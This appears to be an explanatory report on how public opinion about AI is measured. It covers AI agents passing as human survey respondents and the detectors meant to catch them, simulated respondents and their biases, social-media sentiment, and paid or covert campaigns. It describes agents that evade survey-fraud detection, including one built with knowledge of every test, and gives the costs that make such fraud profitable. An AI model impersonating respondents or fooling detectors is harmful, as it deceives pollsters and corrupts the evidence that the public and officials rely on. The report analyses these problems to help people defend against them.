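The simplest remedy is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid it, and none showed signs of using it, compared with four of 50 in the basic version, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Rilla and colleagues report that in an earlier study of paid online work, up to 24% of people used a language model despite such a request. Disabling copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, 29% of those who couldn't paste gave one-word or irrelevant answers, and some seem to have disabled the block.

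Detection works much better on behaviour than on text. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors could recognise answers a model had written from scratch, had partial success with answers it had revised, and did little better than chance when an agent completed the survey in the role of a particular person. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the probability of ranking an AI response as more suspicious than a human one from 61% to 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

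Zhang and colleagues' tests did better because they also recorded how respondents typed and used the page. But those tests depend partly on secrecy. They never detected an agent built by an expert who knew all of them, but they detected six agents built without that knowledge every time. A company that publishes its detector lets outsiders check it but also helps people evade it. Letting independent researchers test the detector in confidence would meet much of Westwood's objection to Prolific.

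### Incentives, identity checks and random recruitment

Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center argues that the business model of opt-in surveys invites fraud. Someone who used AI to complete 200 surveys a day on each of five fake accounts, at $1 per survey, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel, who answers about two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, could make only about $22 a month by cheating.

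A fraudster would make the full $30,000 only if the agents cost almost nothing and nobody stopped them. Westwood put the cost of a completed survey at about five cents, which would leave $28,500. The agent that evaded all of Zhang and colleagues' tests cost $6.23 a survey, more than six times the $1 reward, and took 22.5 minutes. At that speed, 200 surveys would take 75 hours, so each account would need several copies of the agent running at once, and every copy would lose money. Good detection can therefore make fraud unprofitable without making it impossible, at least until agents become cheaper.

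Someone who wants to change a poll's result doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 false responses would cost about $324. The main obstacle would be getting 52 accounts into the same survey, which panel companies try to make harder by checking identity. Verasight requires its members to have a phone number from a major US carrier, match public records and answer from the place where they registered, according to its paper *Solving the Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Prolific checks identity documents and promises customers twice the cost of any response found to come from an agent, according to its chief executive's open letter (Bradley (2026), in *The AI agent debate in online research*).

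These checks establish who opened an account, but someone who has passed them can still let an agent answer. Litman also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk identities on Facebook. A check can remove honest people too. When Mercer kept only respondents who matched a voter file, the remaining sample was more prone to say "yes" to everything. Westwood warns that identity checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive topics. In a survey about AI, the checks could also screen out the people who worry most about surveillance.

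Proof of personhood is meant to confirm that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. If it worked, it would limit the fraudster in Kennedy's example to one account and $6,000 a month. It would not show whether the account holder had written the answers, so a panel would still need to limit how many surveys each member can take.

Random recruitment makes it far harder to plant false respondents, because nobody can volunteer. To place 52 agents in a panel like Pew's, an attacker would need the cooperation of 52 people whose addresses the organisation had randomly drawn. Westwood thinks samples of this kind are probably immune to mass infiltration. NORC also recommends them, though it gains from the advice and accepts that some risk remains. Kennedy acknowledges that a panel member could still ask a chatbot for the answers. The pay gives panel members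 little reason to do so, but someone who finds a question about AI policy confusing might do it anyway, and the pollster would record the chatbot's answer as that person's opinion.

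## Simulated respondents in place of people

A simulated respondent openly stands in for people, unlike an AI agent that passes for a human survey participant. Using one deceives nobody as long as the publisher labels the results. Vendors also call these simulations "digital twins" or, confusingly, "synthetic respondents".

Much of the appeal of simulated respondents is their low price. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. A simulation costs far less and can be ready the same day.

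### How a silicon sample works

Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* describes the simplest method. A researcher writes a profile, such as a white, college-educated woman in Utah who earns $70,000 a year, and has a language model answer a survey question as that person. The researcher repeats this with thousands of profiles and pools the answers into percentages like a poll's. Commercial versions add more information. Aaru, a New York start-up, gives its simulated people the news they would probably read, and its competitor Electric Twin uses clients' data about their audiences.

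How the model answers also affects the result. If 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy, a model that picks the most likely answer every time will report 100% support. Some researchers therefore ask the model for the probability of each answer.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2023), using OpenAI's early model GPT-3. They argued that a model given someone's background could reproduce the links between ideas and attitudes found among real people with that background. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) recounts one test in which they asked GPT-3 to describe Democrats or Republicans in four words. It usually gave four words, but like the human participants, it sometimes wrote a short essay or nothing at all.

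Objections soon followed. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) found that models' opinions did not match those of the US public. According to Key, training on human feedback moved them closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and every model represented Mormons and widows poorly. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as people with different backgrounds. Its answers were fairly accurate on average but varied too little, and background predicted opinion differently than it did among real people. The same prompt also gave different results at different times.

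### A test on European attitudes to AI

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) tested newer models on attitudes to AI itself. The study used Special Eurobarometer 554, a survey conducted in all 27 European Union countries in April and May 2024, and kept only respondents aged 18 to 65 who had not retired. It built a profile of each respondent from 19 characteristics, including country, education, occupation, exposure to AI at work and trust in institutions. Four models then answered the questionnaire as that person.

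The researchers combined the answers into three scores from 1 to 4, with higher scores more favourable to AI. The first covered AI's general effects on things like the economy and quality of life (10,935 people). The second covered its usefulness at work, and the third covered specific workplace uses, such as selecting job applicants, monitoring workers and firing them automatically (12,583 people each). The table shows how far each model's average was from the real average, and the standard deviation of its answers as a percentage of the real standard deviation.

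| Model | General effects: error in average | General effects: spread | Workplace uses: error in average | Workplace uses: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.07 | 54% | −0.26 | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.02 | 85% | −0.27 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.01 | 78% | −0.33 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.18 | 133% | −0.69 | 56% |

Three of the four models nearly matched the real average on AI's general effects. All four were too negative about workplace uses, where real people averaged about 2.4 and Grok about 1.7.

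The models were weaker at predicting individuals. On general effects, the correlation between a person's real and simulated scores was between 0.37 and 0.40. The researchers also trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on other respondents' real answers. Given the same background information, it reached 0.52. On workplace uses, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.37 for the models and 0.54 for the random forest.

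On general effects, the models ranked age and education groups almost perfectly, but Grok made the differences between education groups more than three times too large, and GPT made them 1.8 times too large. Claude got their size nearly right. The models were less reliable on differences between countries. On workplace uses, Claude's country averages had a correlation of 0.65 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for both GPT and Grok.

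D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also checked which characteristics best predicted people's attitudes. The top ten predictors in each simulated sample included at least seven of the top ten among real people. But exposure to AI at work, which best predicted real people's views on workplace uses, ranked fourth in Claude's simulation. A researcher relying on that simulation would have underestimated how much this exposure matters.

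The researchers call these results cautiously encouraging, but the test was easier than simulating a public from nothing. The profiles came from real respondents, so somebody had already recruited a sample. The researchers excluded people who answered "don't know" to the scored questions and told the models to always choose a number from 1 to 4. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model can predict when people have no opinion. The survey took place in 2024, and its published results may also have been in the models' training data.

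### How a correct average can hide disagreement

Suppose 100 people rate AI's effect on society from 1 (very negative) to 4 (very positive), and a model simulates the same 100 people:

| | Very negative (1) | Fairly negative (2) | Fairly positive (3) | Very positive (4) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Simulation | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |

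The real and simulated averages match exactly, and both groups split evenly between negative and positive. But 60 of the real people hold strong views, compared with 10 of the simulated ones. An official who saw only the simulation would expect a mild reaction to almost any policy. The simulated spread is 56% of the real one, close to Claude's 54% on general effects.

This loss is common because people with identical profiles still disagree. Statisticians divide the total variation in a set of answers into two parts:

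**total variance = variance between profiles' averages + average variance within profiles**

A simulation that gives each profile its typical answer keeps the differences between profiles but loses those among people who share a profile. The random forest in the Eurobarometer study had the same problem. Its averages were almost perfect, but its answers had only about half the real spread. Erratic answers add variation, but that doesn't help if it doesn't match the variation among real people. Grok's scores on general effects varied more than people's did, and its average was the least accurate of the four.

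Courtney Kennedy of Pew Research Center lists three recurring findings from studies of simulated opinion, including some of Pew's own experiments. The estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate disagreement. A simulation can both stereotype groups and understate disagreement. When Claude simulated people's scores for AI's usefulness at work, the overall spread was about half the real one but the differences between age groups were more than twice the real ones, so people of the same age came out too similar.

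The finding about Republicans does not hold in every test. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built 1,000 simulated Americans from census records, added political attitudes predicted from about 15,000 real interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate their answers to 16 questions. The average error was 11.7 percentage points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The simulation also moved both parties' answers towards an even split, which is the opposite of stereotyping. That may partly be because the researchers had to guess each simulated person's party. They estimated that guessed traits like this accounted for over half of the total error.

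The same test shows where simulation works best. The simulated answers missed President Trump's approval rating by 2.1 points, about as close as another real poll would come, but missed awareness of recent events in Venezuela by 12.8. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump, whereas the Venezuela events happened after the model's training. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample repeats the model's mistakes. Morris and colleagues published the test for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, but they also reported the simulation's successes.

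Most questions about AI policy are more like the Venezuela question than the Trump one. They concern new proposals that few pollsters have asked about, and party loyalty predicts the answers poorly.

### Where simulation could help

Simulations are easiest to defend when their results will be checked against real people's answers. Gallup is testing simulated people based on in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its probability panel. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, see possible uses in refining questions before a survey, exploring new ideas and modelling hard-to-reach groups. Gallup says it won't use simulations for its published population estimates. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that academics' failures don't show that a better-funded system must fail. He also shared a comparison in which the company's method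 beat a published one.

Some evidence supports using simulations to pilot research. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. It also cites a study in which models did not show the human tendency to agree with survey questions (acquiescence), and reacted to wording changes that don't affect people. A simulated pilot might therefore help a pollster choose which message to test, but fail to reveal that a question leads people to say "yes".

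A simulation can produce a thousand respondents from any group, but it may be least accurate for the rare groups that pollsters struggle to reach. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulations in a Singapore study were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. Nate Silver writes in Silver Bulletin that pollsters can detect a shift in such a group's opinion only by reaching its members.

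A small sample of real people can correct a simulation:

**corrected average = simulated average for everyone + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed**

Suppose a simulation of 10,000 people puts support for an AI law at 40%. Researchers then survey a random 500 of those people and find 50% support. The simulation had predicted 42% for the same 500, so the researchers add the eight-point difference to the original 40% and get a corrected figure of 48%.

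Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who studies simulation at Princeton, told Key that combining real and simulated answers in this way is "kind of like magic". The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. If the correlation between real and simulated answers is ρ, and the analyst gives the simulated answers the best possible weight, n real answers become about as precise as n/(1 − ρ²) real answers alone. The Eurobarometer study's best correlation for general effects was 0.40, which would make 1,000 real answers about as precise as 1,190. The random forest's correlation of 0.52 would raise that to about 1,370, so a researcher who already has enough real answers to train an ordinary statistical model may gain more from such a model than from simulation. The correction does not remove selection bias from the human sample.

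### Asking an AI company's model about AI

When a language model stands in for people in a survey about AI, it is an example of what the public is asked to judge, and the company that built it has an interest in the answer. A developer that asks its model what the public wants, then changes the model's rules to match, may be treating the effects of its own training as public opinion, and only answers from real people would reveal the mistake.

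Models seem to overrate AI in some ways. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models and found that giving a job an AI-related title, with all other details unchanged, raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Real salaries for the AI jobs were less than 3% higher than for the matched jobs. This test measured how models value AI, not how they judge the public's opinion of it. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) is more relevant because it compared simulated people with their real counterparts. It found that the simulations tended to be "pro-technology".

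But the Eurobarometer study found that all four models' answers were too negative about AI in the workplace. One possible reason is that developers train models to raise concerns about surveillance and unfair dismissal, though the study did not test this. Because the bias changes direction with the question, an analyst can't correct a simulated poll by subtracting a fixed amount of enthusiasm for AI.

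The error also varies by model. On AI's usefulness at work, Gemini's average was 0.15 too high and Grok's was 0.42 too low, so the choice of model could move the result by more than half a point on a four-point scale. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues cite a study by Cummins (2026) that built samples of simulated respondents in 252 ways and found that their accuracy varied substantially. A campaigner could put the same question to several models and publish the most convenient result.

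Simulations are also poorly suited to tracking opinion over time. A model trained on text from before ChatGPT's release would have had little basis for predicting the jump in concern that Pew recorded in 2023. And if a company updates its model between two simulated polls, the update alone can shift the results in a way that looks like a change in public opinion.

### Simulated opinion presented as polling

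The clearest case of simulated opinion reaching the public as a poll is a March 2026 announcement by the American non-profit Heartland Forward (2026). The group announced that 88% of Americans viewed maternal mortality as a serious problem and that there was "a clear national mandate" for action. The figures came from a simulation by Aaru. A note at the end mentioned a "simulation-based polling methodology" but also described it as "surveying general-population adults".

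Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), the accompanying summary, used the language of polling throughout. It stated that nearly 60% of "respondents" reported that they or someone close to them had had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, although the respondents were simulated. It gave no sample size and claimed that Aaru's method, unlike traditional polling, was not subject to bias.

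The news site Axios then reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The simulated figures were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, so an error of three points could have put both below half. After criticism, Axios added a note to *Olivia Walton* (2026) identifying Aaru as an AI simulation firm. Its later story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), reported the 88% as the view of Americans without mentioning a simulation. In July, Heartland Forward's campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 real voters, and Axios reported that 77% thought maternal health needed to improve. That was a different question, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the 88%.

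Pollsters can also mix simulated answers with real ones. According to Silver Bulletin, the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" a poll of 373 people with 114 AI agents, which made up 23% of the combined sample. If the agents' answers differed from the public's by 10 points, they would have moved the result by 2.3 points.

Politicians are interested too. Key writes that the company Prime Radiant was preparing simulated voters to help canvassers in a British mayoral election, and that a Downing Street chief of staff had reportedly experimented with them. Ministers could use simulations to test an idea without leaking it. But Jon Nash, Prime Radiant's co-founder, told Key that there was little demand for simulated evidence in policy work because it lacks credibility.

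Some polling organisations now separate simulated results from polls. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* that it would leave simulated results out of its averages. In June 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) went further. Its *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, and requires researchers to identify AI-generated cases and explain how they produced them. Under those rules, Heartland Forward could still publish its 88% figure as a prediction by Aaru's model, but could not call it a poll or attribute it to respondents.

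## Social media posts as a measure of opinion

Social media posts are almost as cheap to collect as simulated answers, and people write them without being asked by a pollster. Developers read them to see how people react to their products, and some researchers treat the sentiment in posts about AI as public sentiment.

### How posts become a sentiment score

Researchers collect posts that contain certain keywords. A program called a classifier then labels the tone of each post, and the researchers count the labels by day or week.

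The simplest classifiers use a list of positive and negative words. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) used one called VADER to score tweets from −1 to +1 over the 100 days after ChatGPT's release. The average score was 0.27 near the end, which the paper took to mean that public opinion was "neither polarized nor blindly optimistic". But an average can't rule out polarization, because very positive and very negative tweets can cancel out.

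For *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between its release on 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. Ready-made classifiers agreed poorly with human judgement, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT. It labelled 31% of the tweets positive, 51% neutral and 18% negative. One of the researchers checked 500 random tweets by hand and found the model's label correct for 87% of them.

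### Who uses the platform, and who posts

In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 18% of US adults said they ever use X, formerly Twitter. The share was 31% among people under 30 and 7% among those aged 65 and over, and 23% among men and 14% among women. In 2025, 26% of adults used Reddit, which was also most popular with young people, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025).

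Most users of a platform post little or nothing. Pew Research Center (2024) found that about half of American adults on TikTok had never posted a public video, and that the most active quarter produced 98% of the group's total. Its earlier research on Twitter found a similar imbalance.

Suppose 60% of the most active quarter dislike AI, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 37.5% of users dislike it, but so do the authors of 59% of the posts (0.98 × 60% + 0.02 × 30%). Meng's identity for selection bias extends to this case:

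**error = ρ × (s/m) × σ**

m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the number of posts per person, and ρ is the correlation between how much people post and whether they hold the opinion. As before, σ measures how much opinion varies. If everyone posts either once or never, s/m equals √((1 − f)/f) and the formula is the same as Meng's. Counting each account once removes the extra weight of prolific posters but still leaves out people who never post.

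Changes in who posts can also look like changes of mind. The tweets about ChatGPT became more critical over the nine weeks, which Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute mainly to new people joining the discussion. People whose jobs involve programming tended to join early, while those whose jobs involve a lot of writing joined later and were less likely to be positive. Early enthusiasts may also have become less positive, but a falling sentiment score isn't enough to show that.

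### What the ranking algorithm shows

People who follow the AI debate on social media see the posts that the platform's ranking algorithm selects. *Dream machine* (2026) argues that outrage attracts the most engagement, so hostility to AI looks more common online than it is, while a "silent majority" adopts the technology. The paper doesn't measure the effect of ranking, and the polling it cites doesn't show such a majority. Nearly a third of consumers across 17 markets felt more positive about generative AI tools than a year earlier, and 22% felt more negative.

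Content on video platforms leans the other way. The newsletter Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026 and found that videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by about three to one. But AI-made memes and visual effects accounted for 43% of the views of the embracing videos. If they also made up 43% of the embracing videos, leaving them out would cut the ratio to about 1.7 to one. Someone who posts an AI-made meme is willing to use AI, but may still want the government to regulate it.

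One reader objected that platforms push AI videos whether or not people want them, and that people also watch things they hate. View counts don't distinguish these viewers from people who like the videos.

### What the classifier misreads

A word list may score "Great, it deleted my file again" as praise. Language models usually handle irony better, but even people disagree about tone. Three people who labelled the same 500 tweets for Rauchfleisch and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

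A fairly accurate classifier can still badly misestimate the share of posts in a category. Suppose 10% of posts are negative, and a classifier catches 85% of them but also mislabels 10% of the others as negative. It will report that 17.5% of posts are negative, of which 8.5 points are correctly labeled and 9 are mislabeled. Trends are less distorted if those error rates stay constant, in which case a true rise of 10 points will appear as a rise of 7.5.

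Even when a post is correctly labeled, a reader can mistake a complaint about one product for an opinion about AI. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,000 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the negative share of posts about the company's models rose by 16 percentage points, the largest rise in the study. Much of the anger came from people who wanted to use R1 but met errors and downtime. Posts mentioning a single DeepSeek model had risen from 119 to 2,253, so a reader could mistake the effects of growing demand for growing dislike.

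The long-term trends also differed by company. The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% to 46% over three years, while the share for Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27% over two. If the posts had mainly expressed a general view of AI, the two trends should have been more alike.

### Posts and surveys from the same period

*Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) combines questionnaires with an analysis of posts on X to study how people perceive AI's risks and benefits. Pew's December 2022 survey can be used as a rough check on the posts about ChatGPT's launch that Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied, because it falls within the nine weeks they covered.

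| Evidence | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about ChatGPT (Rauchfleisch and colleagues) | November 2022 – February 2023 | 31% | 18% |
| US adults on AI in daily life (Pew survey) | December 2022 | 15% | 38% |
| Reddit posts about AI models (Rahimzadeh and colleagues) | October 2022 – December 2025 | 20% | 38% |
| TikTok and YouTube videos (Free Systems) | 2026 | About three for each negative one | – |
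| US adults on AI in daily life (Pew survey) | June 2026 | 9% | 52% |

Positive tweets outnumbered negative ones by 13 points, while concerned American adults outnumbered excited ones by 23. The two measures cover different subjects, since someone can enjoy a new chatbot and still worry about AI in daily life. They also cover different populations, since most of the tweets came from outside the United States. But a policymaker could not have learned from the tweets that concern was already far more common than excitement among Americans. Results also vary by platform, with Reddit leaning negative and the videos leaning positive.

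### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 15 months. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. The company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored the model for paying customers.

The protest came from a small number of accounts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag in all languages until the end of March 2026 and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, or about ten per account. The posts had 58 million views, but those 6,270 accounts could have produced all the views if each had seen about 15% of the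 posts.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying subscribers, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Protest posts then reached their highest level.

A vocal minority may have made a niche preference look like widespread opposition. Editor J's *GPT-4o Retires* estimates that the 0.1% of users who still used GPT-4o daily amounted to roughly 800,000 people. On that estimate, fewer than one in 100 of even those users would have posted under the hashtag.

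The other reading is that the average hid people with a great deal to lose. Wu found 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model, and 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its accuracy. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. A usage figure counts these people the same as someone who selected GPT-4o out of habit.

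The 0.1% figure also understates how many people preferred the model. Free users could not choose it, as APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Many people also never change the default. Before GPT-5, only 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Willison (2025) took this as a sign of how few people used the menu of models. By January, OpenAI had spent months making newer models warmer in response to the complaints, so the figure can't show how many people in August wanted GPT-4o back.

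The posts showed that removing GPT-4o without warning would hurt some people badly, which was reason enough to restore it while they adjusted. The number of people using the model matters more in deciding whether to maintain it indefinitely. Neither the posts nor the usage figure measures how many customers preferred GPT-4o.

### Praise that looked fake

Some #keep4o supporters objected to being dismissed as spam or fake accounts. In September 2025, Altman suspected the same of posts favorable to OpenAI. On a Reddit forum for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, many people were announcing that they had switched to Codex, OpenAI's rival tool. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'* reports that Altman wrote that he assumed it was "all fake/bots", although he knew that Codex was growing strongly.

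Altman suggested that real people had picked up the verbal habits of language models, and that very active internet users tend to drift in the same direction. Benzinga's *Twitter And Reddit Feeling Fake?* (2025) reports that he also blamed platforms' pressure for engagement and astroturfing by rival companies. These were impressions, and Altman had a commercial interest in describing Codex's growth as real. But he could compare the posts with the company's usage data, which outside readers can't do.

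Each explanation would call for a different correction. If real people now write like chatbots, deleting everything that sounds artificial will remove sincere opinions. If users copy one another, their posts contain fewer independent judgements than their number suggests. For n posts with an average correlation r between any two, the equivalent number of independent posts is:

**n/(1 + (n − 1)r)**

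If the opinions in 1,000 posts have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the posts provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, even if every author is real and sincere. If companies are paying for praise, anyone using the posts to measure opinion has to find out who is behind the accounts.

### What posts can show that surveys can't

Posts can reveal a problem before pollsters know to ask about it. Pew asks its main question about AI roughly once a year, but the #keep4o protest began within hours of OpenAI discontinuing GPT-4o in August 2025. Before then, few pollsters would have thought to ask whether people would grieve for a discontinued model. After GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, Reddit users quickly pointed out that voice and video features from the demonstration were missing. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of posts about unmet expectations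 rose by 19 percentage points.

People also give reasons that a questionnaire might leave out. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,576 Reddit posts and found that personal experience was the most common reason for trusting or distrusting generative AI. In the videos that Free Systems classified as resisting AI, the largest theme was the theft of creative work, at 22%, while data centres accounted for 6%.

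Those percentages don't show how common each reason is among the public, because artists who make videos for a living are more likely than most people to post a video about AI art. But a developer that finds a new complaint in posts can survey a random sample of its users within days to learn how many share it and how much it matters to them.

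## Covert and paid campaigns about AI

Some posts about AI are written by people who are paid or who pose as someone else, and these can be mistaken for sincere public opinion. Investigators exposed several such campaigns in 2026, for and against the AI industry. Investors and officials also made the opposite mistake, dismissing sincere opponents as paid agents. Both mistakes have occurred in the American debate over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

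### A Chinese campaign against American data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese, hid their location, and asked for short English comments that would appear to come from ordinary Americans. OpenAI thinks they belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show that China's central government ordered the campaign.

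The comments and cartoons blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills. Some dealt with a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power suppliers to be available in future, and drew on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Accounts on X posted the comments and cartoons alongside links to genuine news stories. A document the team uploaded to ChatGPT described broader plans to create believable everyday characters on Facebook, buy advertisements and keep backup accounts. The team also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Chinese dissidents.

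The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected the group to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. The company put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, told reporters that the debate already existed and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded in interfering in it, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

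On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. X did not say who ran the accounts, how many people saw the posts or what the other accounts were doing. Walker (2026) reported the finding under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which was much stronger than the article, where organic opposition was called "very real".

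Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended X accounts for a hashtag that appeared in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that some of X's examples had already appeared in OpenAI's report. The two announcements therefore at least partly describe the same campaign, and counting them as separate discoveries would overstate the activity.

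Linvill's claim that "no real humans" had seen the posts goes further than his evidence. A post can have readers without getting any likes, and a search for one hashtag could miss other posts from the 200 accounts. But low engagement is normal for this kind of operation. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls an analysis of six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes, although the most successful drew 31,303 engagements.

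High engagement doesn't prove that a campaign reached real people, because engagement is cheap to buy. In a test of sponsored posts, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, got 206,234 views and 17,442 fake comments for €252.

### Paid influencers and fake accounts on the industry's side

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (16 November 2026) is the largest investigation of paid posts about AI. It concluded that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts did not disclose any payment. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that criticises the industry and campaigns for AI companies to take safety more seriously.

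The evidence comes from the links in the posts, which sent readers through a tracking address before they reached an article. The address recorded which influencer had sent them and for which campaign. Many links also carried a label naming Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the visit. Urban Legend's 2023 terms promised to pay creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts with these links. Most of the posts had nothing to do with AI, but at least two dozen of the campaigns did.

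The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", and that the Trump administration was right about China and AI chips. Some campaigns defended Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for selling to China. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, so clients on that side of the debate may have bought posts too.

The links are strong evidence that the posts were part of an organised marketing programme, but weaker evidence of who the clients were. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group linked to the Trump adviser David Sacks. This suggests that the group may have paid for those campaigns, but somebody else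 could have paid to promote the same articles. Model Republic wrote that the influencers had "likely" received money, but the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export to China*, leaves out "likely".

Urban Legend declined to comment. Three websites that carried some of the articles, Trending Politics, Lyceum and Upward News, did not respond to Model Republic's questions.

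The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, summarised a WIRED investigation that found that Build American AI's vendors had also approached "left-of-center" influencers with audiences interested in lifestyle and family, and that the resulting advertisements did not disclose who had funded them. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the campaign encouraged influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's.

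Other campaigns seem to have targeted particular bills. In January 2026, a day after President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, conservative influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review exports of advanced chips to America's adversaries (Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*). More than a dozen accounts posted almost identical criticisms within 27 hours, and two made the same typo. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes a similar burst of posts in February against a Florida bill to regulate large data centres.

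Matching typos are good evidence that people copied from a common script, but they don't prove that anyone was paid. The copying alone makes the posts misleading to a legislator trying to judge public opinion, even if everyone who repeated the script believes it.

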